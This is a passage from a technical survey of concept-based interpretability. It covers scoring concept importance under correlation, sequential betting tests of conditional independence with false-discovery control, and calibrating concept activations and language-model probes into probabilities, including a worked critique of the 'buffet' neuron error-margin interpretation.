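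When concepts are correlated, a concept can also carry information about a network's prediction without the network using it. Suppose "striped" and "hoofed" always occur together, and the network uses only "striped". Ablation inside the network gives all the credit to "striped". ConceptSHAP gives each concept half, since the auxiliary network can recover the prediction from either one. This split is reasonable as a measure of how informative each concept is, but an analyst who read it as a measure of use would wrongly conclude that the network relies on "hoofed".

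Sobol indices are similarly ambiguous when concepts are correlated. If the output is the sum of two independent, normally distributed concepts, each with a variance of 1, each concept has a total index of 0.5. If their correlation is instead 0.8, the variance of the sum is 3.6, but only 0.36 of either concept's variance remains once the other is fixed, so each total index is 0.36 / 3.6 = 0.1. CRAFT avoids this drop by using independent masks even when the concepts are correlated.

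The drawback is that the masks create combinations that may never occur in the data, such as stripes without an animal. If "striped" and "hoofed" always occur together, a network that uses only one of them, one that requires both, and one that accepts either give identical outputs on every photograph. Their ablation scores differ only because ablation tests combinations missing from the data. The scores correctly describe what each network would do with those combinations, but may not describe how it handles any real photograph.

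Some factorizations produce unrealistic activations even before masking. Principal components can give negative values in a layer whose outputs are never negative. Fel and colleagues measured how far reconstructions were from the nearest real activation in ResNet50. The score was 0.36 for principal components and 0.29 for both k-means and non-negative factorization. Non-negative concepts keep the activation non-negative under CRAFT's masks, but the masked activation may still be unlike any that a photograph would produce.

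### Scoring features in language models

In a language model, a sparse autoencoder may have many thousands of features instead of 25 concepts. Ablating feature i means subtracting uᵢdᵢ from the activation, where dᵢ is the feature's direction and uᵢ is its amount. Subtracting from the original activation rather than from the autoencoder's reconstruction keeps the reconstruction error from changing the starting prediction. Only features with a non-zero amount need testing, but each requires another run of the later layers.

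Attribution approximates all these effects at once. The change from removing feature i is roughly

uᵢ × (∇g(a) · dᵢ)

One gradient is enough to score every feature in the layer. The method is again gradient times input, so it is accurate if the output is nearly linear between the original and ablated activations. Arora and colleagues used gradient-based attribution in their 2026 comparison of neurons with autoencoder features.

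Neither single ablation nor its gradient approximation can detect features that can replace each other, as in the OR example. Detecting them requires removing several features at once, as Ahmad and colleagues did when they searched for the singular directions that GPT-2 Small needs. If either of two directions is enough, such a search can keep one and discard the other, which then looks unimportant even though it could have replaced the one kept.

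## How can one tell whether a concept's importance is more than chance?

An explanation of a network that rates lung nodules might give a nodule's size a score of 0.6 and its spiculation, the spikes along its edge, a score of 0.5. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) ask whether a radiologist should attach any statistical meaning to such a difference. The TCAV t-test can't settle this, since it only checks whether one concept's average score differs from 0.5. Teneggi and Sulam instead define a concept as unimportant if it is statistically independent of the network's output. One can test for this independence on data and limit how often one mistakes an unimportant concept for an important one.

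### Three ways to be unimportant

Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Here they are the network's output for a class, such as "dog", and the amount of a concept in a photograph, measured by the activation along its concept vector. The vectors can come from the text half of a model such as CLIP, so a user can test a concept by typing its name. Teneggi and Sulam define three null hypotheses, the claims that a test tries to refute:

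- Global: across photographs, the output is independent of the concept.
- Global conditional: the output is independent of the concept once the amounts of all other concepts on the list are known.
- Local: for one photograph, adding the concept to a set of concepts already observed leaves the distribution of the output unchanged.

Their example for the first two is the class "dog". If dogs in photographs often carry sticks, the output for "dog" is related to "stick", and the global null is false. But "stick" may add no information once "tail" and "paws" are known, and then the conditional null is true. This second result depends on which other concepts are on the list, so "stick" could become important again if "tail" and "paws" were removed.

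The output for a single photograph is one fixed number, so testing the local null requires first generating a distribution of outputs. Teneggi and Sulam do this by sampling activations that match the photograph's values for some concepts. For example, they might collect outputs for activations with the same amount of "tail" as the photograph, then for activations with the same amounts of both "tail" and "paws". If both sets of outputs have the same distribution, "paws" is unimportant for this photograph given "tail".

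Even a linear classifier needs a test, because zero sensitivity to a concept does not guarantee that the output is statistically independent of it. The sensitivity is zero when the concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's weights. Teneggi and Sulam prove that this neither implies independence nor follows from it, for activations of length one in three or more dimensions. If activations can have any length, two units are enough to show why. Suppose the output is a₁, which encodes stripes, and the concept is a₂, which encodes grass. If striped animals usually stand on grass, the output is statistically related to grass although the classifier ignores a₂. For the other direction, suppose the output is a₁ + a₂, the concept is a₁, and a₂ always equals b − a₁, where b varies independently of a₁. The output then equals b, which is independent of the concept, yet the sensitivity is 1 for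 every photograph and so is the TCAV score.

The global test would therefore report a concept as important when the classifier does not use it, and miss a concept that the classifier does use. Conditioning on the other unit corrects both errors, but only if that unit's concept is on the list.

### Betting against the null

The test is a game in which a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the null is false. Each round t changes the wealth K as follows:

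Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + vₜκₜ)

Here v is the fraction of wealth the bettor stakes, chosen before seeing the round's data, and κ is a payoff between −1 and 1. The bettor wins by telling real data from fake. For the global null, the fake data come from swapping the concept amounts of two photographs. For the conditional null, they come from replacing the amount of "stick" with a random draw typical of photographs with the same amounts of the other concepts, a step called conditional randomization. The local test compares the two sets of outputs described above.

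If the null hypothesis is true, real and fake data follow the same distribution, so the payoff averages zero whatever the bettor has learned, and the expected wealth never rises above 1. If it is false, the bettor can learn from earlier rounds which combinations of output and concept are typical of real data, and the wealth tends to grow.

The test rejects the null when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false rejection. If the null is true, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 during the game is at most 1 in 20. An analyst can therefore check the wealth after every round and stop at any time. Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly would produce too many false positives.

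At α = 0.05, the wealth has to reach 20. That takes 32 rounds if it grows by 10% a round and 62 rounds if it grows by 5%.

In practice, the wealth fluctuates. Suppose each round is a guess at which data are real, with a fifth of the wealth at stake. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. With 50% correct guesses, the average factor is 1. With 60%, the wealth typically grows by about 2% a round and needs about 150 rounds on average to reach 20. Staking everything would be a mistake even at 60%, because the first wrong guess would reduce the wealth to zero. Teneggi and Sulam adjust the stake with an algorithm that learns from past payoffs.

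### Ranking by rejection time

The number of rounds before rejection also gives a ranking, with the fastest concept counted as the most important. Teneggi and Sulam see this as an advantage over p-values, which don't measure the size of an effect. But rejection times don't measure size alone either. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, analysed related tests that bet on how much a predictor's error increases when a random draw replaces one of its inputs. For small effects and the best possible stakes, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by about

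Δ² / (2σ²)

per round, where Δ is the average increase in error and σ² is the variance of the error. An effect of 1 with a standard deviation of 10 therefore takes as long to detect as an effect of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Halving the effect quadruples the time. In the guessing game, going from 60% to 55% correct raises the average from about 150 rounds to about 600, even with the stake reduced to its new optimum.

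Rejection times also vary a lot by chance. For the bettor who is right 60% of the time, the standard deviation is about 120 rounds, so tests of two equally important concepts could easily finish after 80 and 250 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam reduce this problem by averaging over 100 repetitions, but they describe guarantees on rejection times as an open question. The radiologist can use their tests to check whether size and spiculation are each related to the output, but not whether one matters more than the other.

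### Testing twenty concepts at once

If an analyst tests 20 unimportant concepts at α = 0.05 and the tests are independent, the chance of declaring at least one of them important can be as high as 64%. Teneggi and Sulam therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of unimportant concepts among those declared important. With m concepts, the first to be declared important must reach a wealth of m/α, the second m/(2α), the third m/(3α), and so on. For 20 concepts, these thresholds are 400, 200 and 133. A concept whose wealth grows by 10% a round needs 63 rounds to be declared important first, rather than the 32 it would need if tested alone.

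This rule can be very cautious. If all 20 concepts reach a wealth of 300 and go no higher, none reaches 400, so the procedure stops without rejecting any. The e-BH procedure would reject all 20. It finds the largest k such that k concepts each have a wealth of at least m/(kα), and with k = 20 that threshold is only 20. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) studies e-BH for data that arrive over time.

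The guarantee also has a gap, because the rule searches each concept's whole history. It may accept the second concept at a round before the first had reached its own threshold. The highest wealth so far is chosen with hindsight, so it is weaker evidence than the wealth at a stopping point chosen without hindsight. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives a case with two true, dependent nulls where applying e-BH to the highest wealth so far leads to a false discovery rate of about 1.08α.

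That case doesn't break Teneggi and Sulam's rule. With two concepts, one of them would first have to reach 2/α, and each has at most an α/2 chance of doing so under its null. But when some concepts matter and others don't, Teneggi and Sulam's argument doesn't cover the use of hindsight. Tavyrikov and colleagues show that shrinking the highest wealth M, for example to √M − 1, repairs e-BH. But M must then exceed 160,000 to count as 400, which takes 126 rounds at 10% growth.

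### Counting red threes

Teneggi and Sulam first tried the tests on artificial data with known dependence. The tests rejected a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, and they rejected a false one faster when the dependence was stronger. But one version of the conditional test almost never rejected the null hypothesis, no matter how strong the dependence was. It used a linear kernel, a measure of similarity too simple to distinguish the real data from the fake. A failure to reject may therefore reflect a poor choice of kernel.

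In a second experiment, they trained a network to count coloured digits in a grid, with more than 99% accuracy. They set up the grids so that the number of blue zeros influenced the number of green fives, which together with the number of orange threes influenced the number of red threes. They then tested which digits were important for the predicted number of red threes. The global test correctly found no relation to blue twos or purple sevens. The conditional test found that blue zeros add nothing once the other digits are known, although with only 100 samples it ranked blue twos above green fives. For single pictures, green fives were important only if orange threes were also present.

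Teneggi and Sulam contrast this with a heat map of important pixels, which highlighted only the red threes and never the green fives. The heat map may describe the network better, though they consider it potentially misleading. A program that counted red threes perfectly and ignored every other digit would get the same test results, because the dependence is in the pictures, yet erasing the green fives from a picture would not change the program's count. The tests establish a statistical relation between a concept and the output, but showing that the network uses the concept requires an intervention such as ablation.

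### Animals, birds and chainsaws

The remaining experiments used eight models that connect images with text. The baseline is a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which replaces the classifier with a linear function of the concept amounts. In the table, the F1 score measures how well the concepts judged important match those that people had marked as present. Agreement measures how similar the rankings from different models are, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the local tests, the table shows results with one other concept held fixed.

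| Data and method | F1 score | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2, global | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| AwA2, global conditional | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| AwA2, concept bottleneck | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| CUB, local | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Imagenette, global | – | 0.51 |
| Imagenette, global conditional | – | 0.54 |
| Imagenette, concept bottleneck | – | 0.45 |
| Imagenette, local | – | 0.59 |

AwA2 contains photographs of 50 animal species. For each of ten species, Teneggi and Sulam tested ten attributes that the animal has and ten that it lacks, and counted the ten that each method ranked highest as important. The F1 score is therefore the share of these picks that are correct, and random picks would score 0.5 on average. The conditional test scored 0.57, which is not far above that. Part of the reason may be that the score treats every absent attribute as unimportant. The absent attributes for "horse" include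 "stripes", but a good classifier should respond to stripes when deciding whether an animal is a horse or a zebra.

The tests have one clear advantage over the bottleneck model, which is that they keep the original classifier. Its accuracy on these species averaged 99.5%, while the linear replacement reached 95.1%.

The set-up made the task easier on CUB, where the result looks much better. For each of 100 bird photographs, Teneggi and Sulam tested seven attributes that were present and especially typical of the species, and seven that were absent. They took the attributes from human annotations, not from the models. Restricting the sample to birds with a typical attribute raises the share of that species, which changes the outputs even if the model recognises the bird by something else. The score fell to 0.88 when four other concepts were held fixed, because each additional concept then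 adds less information.

Imagenette has ten easily separable classes, such as "chainsaw" and "church", but no concept annotations, so only agreement between models could be measured. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness because all the models received the same photographs, with the same correlations between concepts. The local test showed how a concept can matter for one picture without mattering for its class. "Fishing" may be globally unimportant for "English springer", a dog breed, but it was important for a photograph of an English springer in water.

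### Where the fake values come from

The conditional test's guarantee holds only if the fake concept amounts are drawn from exactly the right distribution. In the earlier example, the network uses "striped" but ignores "hoofed", which usually occurs with it. If the fake amounts of "hoofed" come from photographs with only roughly the same amount of stripes, they will match the stripes less well than the real amounts do. The bettor can win by noticing this mismatch, and with enough rounds the test will reject a true null hypothesis.

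In both artificial experiments, Teneggi and Sulam knew the exact distribution. For real photographs with continuous concept amounts, they estimated it by giving more weight to photographs with similar amounts of the other concepts. They set the weights so that each estimate effectively used 2,000 photographs. That is about a fifth of Imagenette's training set, so "similar" is a loose criterion. They note that increasing the effective number weakens the conditioning until the fake amounts follow the concept's overall distribution.

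Reyero-Lobo and colleagues confirm that the exact guarantee no longer holds when the distribution is estimated. They consider earlier bounds on excess false positives too pessimistic, because those bounds assume the worst possible test statistic, and they derive tighter ones. Every method needs some assumptions. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that, for continuous data, a conditional independence test valid for every possible distribution can't detect any dependence more often than it gives false positives.

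### From chosen concepts to thousands of features

Fake values can also help select features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used knockoffs, which are artificial copies that imitate the correlations among the features but are generated without using the labels. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in the small language model Pythia-70M and trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features and their knockoffs together. A feature passed if its coefficient exceeded its knockoff's by a large enough margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed.

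Enkhbayar's test does not establish the paper's conclusions that about 75% of the features are noise and that at most 10% of the 129 are false. A feature may fail because the test lacks power. The 10% is an average over repetitions, so any single list can contain a larger share of false features. The knockoffs also follow a normal distribution, which imitates sparse features poorly; one of the top three features was active on only 5.2% of the inputs. Finally, the test relates features to the correct labels, so it finds features that contain information about sentiment, whether or not the language model uses them.

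*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) criticises Teneggi and Sulam for correcting only across a small set of concepts chosen in advance. It presents CUTTIE, a method that searches a whole layer for units with information about the true outcome. CUTTIE first tests the layer as a whole, then splits it into smaller and smaller groups of correlated units, and continues only where it has rejected the null. Smaller groups have stricter p-value thresholds. In a layer of 32 units with α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a group of eight, and about 0.0016 for a single unit. This limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%.

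CUTTIE predicts both the outcome and the group's scores from the rest of the layer, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It needs no fake values, but its predictions have to be accurate, and it misses any dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

In simulations with short patterns planted in DNA sequences, some irrelevant patterns tended to occur together with relevant ones. Testing each unit separately, without conditioning on the others, then produced a false discovery in almost every run, as did picking the units with the largest scores. CUTTIE's error rate stayed close to 5%. When two relevant patterns had a correlation of 0.9, CUTTIE needed at least 2,000 sequences to detect single units reliably, but it found a group within almost every pair even in the smallest samples. In a trained model of DNA activity, it selected 112 of 352 units.

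A test can correctly reject the null hypothesis for a concept that does not affect the outcome. In one simulation, the network did not use some of the relevant patterns, so the units for those patterns had no relevance scores and were excluded before the test. With enough data, CUTTIE then selected units for irrelevant patterns that often occurred alongside the missing ones. These units carried information about the outcome beyond what the other remaining units provided, but changing their patterns would not have changed the outcome.

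## How does an activation become a probability that the concept is present?

To turn an activation of 5.2 along "striped" into a probability, an analyst needs other photographs that people have labelled as striped or not. The analyst can count how often photographs with similar activations contain stripes, or fit a curve to the labels. Either way, the result depends on both the activation and how common stripes are among the labelled photographs. This probability is different from the α-TCAV score, which is the probability that a sensitivity is positive.

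### From 5.2 to a percentage

Counting is the most direct method. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 labelled photographs and sets an activation threshold of 4. If 200 photographs have activations above it and 150 of those contain stripes, the estimated probability of stripes above the threshold is 75%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Counting requires no assumption about the shape of the relation between activations and stripes, but it gives activations of 4.1 and 9 the same probability. Dividing the range into more intervals helps only if each interval still contains enough photographs for a reliable estimate.

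Some methods choose a threshold but don't count how often the concept is present above it. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) applies logical rules to the features of a sparse autoencoder, so it needs to decide whether each concept is active. It chooses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of tokens with the concept that lie above the threshold and the share of tokens without it that lie below. This average ignores the base rate, which is how common the concept is among all tokens. If both shares are 90%, the concept is present in 90% of the tokens above the threshold when the base rate is 50%, but in only 8% of them when the base rate is 1%.

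A fitted curve makes use of the exact activation. The usual choice is the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wa + b))

Here a is the activation along the concept vector, and fitting finds the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. Since wa + b is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), each extra unit of activation multiplies the odds by the same factor.

In one simple case the logistic function is exactly right. Suppose activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, around 4 for striped photographs and around 0 for all others. If π is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

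log odds = log(π / (1 − π)) + a − 2

If half of the photographs are striped, an activation of 5.2 means a 96% probability of stripes, but if only 1% are striped, the same activation means a 20% probability. The slope w depends on how well the activation separates striped photographs from the others, and the base rate affects only the constant b.

Without labels to determine w and b, the logistic function only maps numbers into the range from 0 to 1. Applied directly to 5.2, it gives 99.5%. But the length of a concept vector is a convention, and dividing the vector by ten changes 5.2 to 0.52 and 99.5% to 63%. The photograph and the network are unchanged, so neither figure can be the probability of stripes.

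A classifier's own outputs have the same problem. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that class scores can be positive and add up to one without matching how often events occur. In their example, a network sorted 10,000 test photographs into vehicles and animals, and its scores were much too close to 0 and 1. The best correction multiplied the log odds by 0.17 and then the odds by 0.89, which turns a score of 99% for "vehicle" into 66%.

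A CAV trained with logistic regression already has a fitted slope and constant, but they are often unsuitable too. A layer with 2,048 units can usually separate 100 photographs perfectly even if their labels are random, which pushes the fitted probabilities for those photographs towards 0 and 1. Platt scaling keeps the trained classifier and fits a new logistic function to its scores on other labelled photographs. This function has only two parameters, so fitting it takes little data. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases, which can follow any increasing relation but overfits more easily.

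### Checking stated probabilities

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the photographs given a probability of 70% should contain stripes. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the probabilities are from this. It groups the photographs into bins by probability, then averages the absolute difference between the mean probability and the observed share of striped photographs in each bin, weighted by bin size. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the photograph contains stripes, 0 if not), also penalises probabilities that fail to distinguish striped photographs from others.

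Suppose there are ten photographs. Three of the first five contain stripes, and one of the other five does. The table compares three ways of assigning each photograph a probability that it contains stripes.

| Method | First five | Other five | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.245 |
| Recalibrated scores | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Base rate for every photograph | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.240 |

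The original scores are too high by 0.3 for half of the photographs, which makes the ECE 0.15. Recalibration removes this error and lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. Giving every photograph the base rate would also bring the ECE to 0, but it wouldn't distinguish photographs with stripes from those without. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure, log loss. It also warns that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins.

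A low Brier score isn't necessarily impressive either. If stripes occur in 1% of photographs, answering 1% every time gives a score of 0.0099.

A concept vector can rank photographs very well and still produce badly calibrated probabilities. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a random striped photograph scores higher than a random unstriped one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for the original and recalibrated scores in the table.

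### The buffet neuron

In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) wanted to measure how far users can trust a concept inferred from a single neuron. They examined the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets.

The method for naming the neurons came from an earlier study, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023). For each neuron, the researchers took the photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A reasoning program then searched about two million classes from Wikipedia for a label that fitted the objects in the first group but not those in the second. To test a label, the researchers ran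 Google Images results for it through the network.

In the 2024 study, Dalal and colleagues measured two rates for each neuron's three best labels. The target rate is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. The non-target rate, which they call the label's error margin, is the share of images without the concept that activate it. They computed the error margin at four thresholds and kept only labels with a target rate above 80%.

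The table shows the results for neuron 62, labelled "buffet". The last column comes from a later check on ADE20K photographs. The study gives target rates only for the lowest threshold.

| Activation threshold | Target rate, Google | Non-target rate, Google | Non-target rate, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| Above 20% of maximum | – | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| Above 40% of maximum | – | 3.7% | 9.5% |
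| Above 60% of maximum | – | 0.8% | 1.8% |

From the 12.4%, Dalal and colleagues conclude that when the neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum, a buffet detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This reverses a conditional probability. The 12.4% is the probability that the neuron fires when there is no buffet. The probability that there is no buffet when the neuron fires depends on the base rate as well:

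P(buffet, given firing) = 0.836π / (0.836π + 0.327(1 − π))

These figures use the rates for any activation above zero. If half of the images show buffets, about 72% of the images that activate the neuron show one. That share falls to 22% if 10% of the images show buffets, and to about 2.5% if 1% do. At 1%, a collection of 10,000 images contains 100 images of buffets. The neuron fires for about 84 of them and for about 3,240 images without a buffet. The error margin of 32.7% would equal the actual share of wrong detections only if about 45% of the images showed buffets.

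The interpretation also fails at higher thresholds. The target rate cannot increase as the threshold rises, so it is at most 83.6% for all of them. At a base rate of 1%, a firing above 20% of the maximum is therefore right at most 6.4% of the time. It is wrong at least 93% of the time, whereas the interpretation implies at most 12.4%. Above 60% of the maximum, a firing is right at most 51% of the time, and probably much less often, since few buffets may activate the neuron so strongly.

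The check on ADE20K doesn't measure how often the concept is absent when a neuron fires. Dalal and colleagues chose 1,050 images at random and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to add missing annotations. They then tested whether non-target activation was lower on these images than on the Google images, for 33 concepts at four thresholds. Of the 132 tests, 72 were significant at the 5% level. Even if all of them had been, they would only show that the neurons seldom fire on new images without the concept.

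The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of significant tests. "Buffet" was not among the confirmed concepts, and its non-target rate was higher on ADE20K at every threshold. The non-target rate also rose in 21 of the 72 confirmed results. For example, the rate for "crosswalk" above 40% of the maximum rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. Perhaps these results passed because the test compared the strength of activations rather than the share above the threshold. A follow-up test of whether rates fell overall included only the concepts that passed the first test, which makes a favourable result more likely. Even so, its p-value at the highest threshold was 0.058, although the main text lists it as below 0.05.

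The underlying rates are also in some doubt. The 2023 study reports that 72.3% of non-target images activate the "building" neuron to at least 80% of its maximum. The 2024 study gives the same 72.3% for any activation above zero, and only 2.3% for activations above 60% of the maximum, so the two descriptions can't both be right. The non-target images in the 2023 study were those that Google returned for other labels, including "skyscraper", so some of the apparent false alarms for "building" may have been buildings.

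Measuring false alarms is still useful, because a high target rate alone is weak evidence for a label. Dalal and colleagues also reduced false alarms by looking for several neurons firing together. One "skyscraper" neuron fired on 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of other images, while four neurons fired together on 80.6% of skyscraper images and 13.1% of others. A joint firing therefore multiplies the odds of a skyscraper by about 6, compared with 1.8 for the single neuron. They counted the joint firings directly, so they didn't have to assume that the neurons fire independently.

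*ConceptLens* (Dalal and Hitzler, 2024) builds the error margins into a tool for the public. A user uploads a photograph and sees a bar chart of detected concepts, in which a lower margin means higher confidence. A user could easily take a margin of 12% to mean that the detection is 88% certain.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) later tried the labelling method on a second collection of scenes. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, with non-target rates from 23% to 78%. The "fence" neuron had a target rate of 98.75% and a non-target rate of 77.85%. If these rates mean the same as in the earlier work, a firing raises the probability of a fence from 50% to only 56%. The neuron passed a test of whether it responds more strongly to fences (p = 0.0006), but a statistically significant response does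 not make it a reliable detector.

### Evidence in the extreme tail

The buffet neuron had one activation per image, but a transformer has one for every token, which in an image is a small patch, so an analyst must also decide which to use. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (*The SuperActivator Mechanism*, 2025) found that the few highest activations are the best evidence that a concept is present. They tested concept vectors in models for images, text, or both, using datasets in which people had marked where each concept appears.

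Goldberg and colleagues compared the activations inside marked regions with the 98th percentile of activations from samples without the concept. Even in the best layer, only about 40% of the activations inside the regions exceeded that value on average, but most images with a concept contained at least one patch that did. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the activations for both "animal" and "person" were fairly high around the dog, but only those for "animal" reached extreme values.

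Their detector compares the highest activation in a sample with a threshold. Its F1 score is high only if most detections are right and it finds most samples with the concept. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the detector scored 0.83 with vectors from a Llama model. Averaging the activations over all patches scored 0.67, and asking the model directly whether the concept was present scored 0.69. For most concepts, the detector performed best when only the top 5–10% of activations from marked regions passed the threshold, but sparse autoencoder features gave similar results across a wide range of thresholds.

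Goldberg and colleagues explain the tail with a simplified attention head that both reads and writes along the concept vector. In this model, each layer widens the difference between the activations of two tokens:

new difference = (1 + λγV) × old difference

Here γ and λ measure how strongly the head reads and writes the concept, and V is the attention-weighted variance of the activations. When a few activations are much higher than the rest, the differences among the highest ones grow fastest. After many layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences disappear again, but real models have too few layers for this to happen. The theory doesn't explain how the first few activations become higher than the rest.

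A logistic function fitted to individual patches may poorly estimate the probability that a concept is present in the whole image. Suppose a photograph without animals has 100 patches, and each has a 2% chance of exceeding the 98th percentile. If the patches were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one exceeds it. The highest activation also tends to rise with the number of tokens, so a mapping fitted to short texts could overstate the probability of a concept in long ones. Goldberg and colleagues avoid the first problem by setting the threshold on labelled samples, using each sample's highest activation. This produces a yes-or-no detector, and turning its output into a probability would still require counting how often its detections are right.

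### What a fitted probability depends on

A probability is valid for new inputs only if the event is well defined, the labels are reliable, the base rate is known, and the new inputs resemble those used for the fit.

The event needs a definition because "contains stripes" could mean a striped animal, any striped object, or a certain number of striped pixels, and the same activation gives a different probability under each definition. With language models, it is also easy to confuse whether a statement is true with whether the model believes it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) calibrates probes against labels of true, false and neither, but notes that this calibration doesn't make the probabilities the model's own degrees of belief.

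Label errors matter most for rare concepts. If 1% of photographs contain stripes and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the others, about half of the photographs labelled "striped" have no stripes. A mapping from activations to probabilities could match those labels perfectly and still give the wrong probability that a photograph contains stripes.

In *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) calibrated scores for whether generated images contained particular concepts, including unsafe ones. Each raw score was the CLIP cosine similarity between an image and a concept, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to 2,688 human judgments and tested both on 1,152 others. Across six groups of test images, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the raw scores ranged from 0.091 to 0.176. Platt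 scaling reduced it to between 0.057 and 0.107, and isotonic regression to between 0.039 and 0.081.

The corrections can change decisions. In one group, the raw and isotonic scores fell on opposite sides of a 0.6 threshold for 16.9% of the images. Xu and colleagues fitted the mappings to human labels, but they had no record of who made the labels or how closely the annotators agreed, so they treat the labels as a reference and not as the truth. They also fitted each mapping to all 64 concepts together, so it can be calibrated on average but wrong for each concept. For example, if a certain score means one concept is present 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, and both concepts get that score equally often, the shared mapping would give 60% for both.

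An analyst can correct for a changed base rate without new labels if the new rate is known and nothing else has changed. In the example with normal distributions, moving from a base rate of 50% to 1% divides the odds by 99, which lowers a probability of 96% to 20%. *PROBE* (2026), a system for finding rare matches in large collections, makes a related adjustment by fitting its logistic function with an extra constant for the training sample, then dropping this constant when it estimates probabilities for the remaining items.

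The base-rate correction fails if the inputs themselves change. For example, if a network responded more strongly to fences than to the backgrounds in the calibration photographs, a collection with many fences would produce more false alarms for "striped". The share of non-target images that activated the buffet neuron above 20% of its maximum doubled from Google Images to ADE20K. Adjusting the base rate can't correct for such a change, so the analyst needs new labels. Franck and colleagues propose a chart that compares each new probability with its outcome and raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence points to a loss of calibration. The chart doesn't require access to the network, but someone has to keep supplying the outcomes.

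### How calibrated are probes in language models?

Recent calibration results range from nearly perfect to very poor. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four open models to distinguish correct from incorrect medical statements. The probes ranked textbook-style statements fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.775, but their average ECE over four writing styles was 0.341. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.135, and isotonic regression only to 0.234.

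Platt scaling probably did better here because only about 100 statements were available for fitting, whereas Xu and colleagues had thousands of judgments. Small samples also inflate the ECE. If a bin holds ten statements and the correct probability is 50%, the observed share will differ from it by about 0.12 on average by chance. Part of the remaining ECE of 0.135 may therefore be noise. By design, half the statements in the test sets were correct, so even perfect calibration would apply only to that base rate.

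The best threshold also varied with writing style, from 0.04 to 1.00 for one of the models. When Mishra and colleagues applied the probes to a different collection of exam questions, the AUROC fell by 0.21 on average. Recalibration cannot fix this drop, because Platt scaling and isotonic regression change the probabilities but never rank a lower-scoring statement above a higher-scoring one.

Probes can be far better calibrated, at least on familiar data. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.010 or less for two kinds of probe on four types of text from one benchmark. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains probes for calibration directly, by minimising the Brier score, to estimate whether a language model's verdict on an answer is correct. On tasks with objectively correct answers, these probes were better calibrated than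 every alternative tested, for all six models.

Common training choices can worsen calibration. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports no ECE or Brier score for its probes because their training gave extra weight to the rarer class. This weighting shifts the scores, so the paper treats them only as a ranking.

Calibration can also depend on the type of probe. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of models for tissue images, compares linear probes with small neural networks trained on the same activations. With more labelled training images, the expected calibration error (ECE) for one model rose from 0.213 to 0.313 with a linear probe but fell from 0.144 to 0.086 with a small network. Such choices had much less effect on comparisons of how well the models' probes ranked images.

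## What must be assumed to combine the probabilities of several concepts?

Accurate probabilities for single concepts don't determine the probability of a combination. Suppose a blurred photograph of an animal has a 50% chance of showing stripes and a 50% chance of showing hooves. The chance that it shows both is 50% if the animal is either a zebra or a lion, 0% if it is either a tiger or a brown horse, and 25% if stripes and hooves are independent. A method that combines concepts into a rule or a label therefore needs an assumption about how the concepts depend on each other, usually that they are independent.

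### Softmax and separate sigmoids

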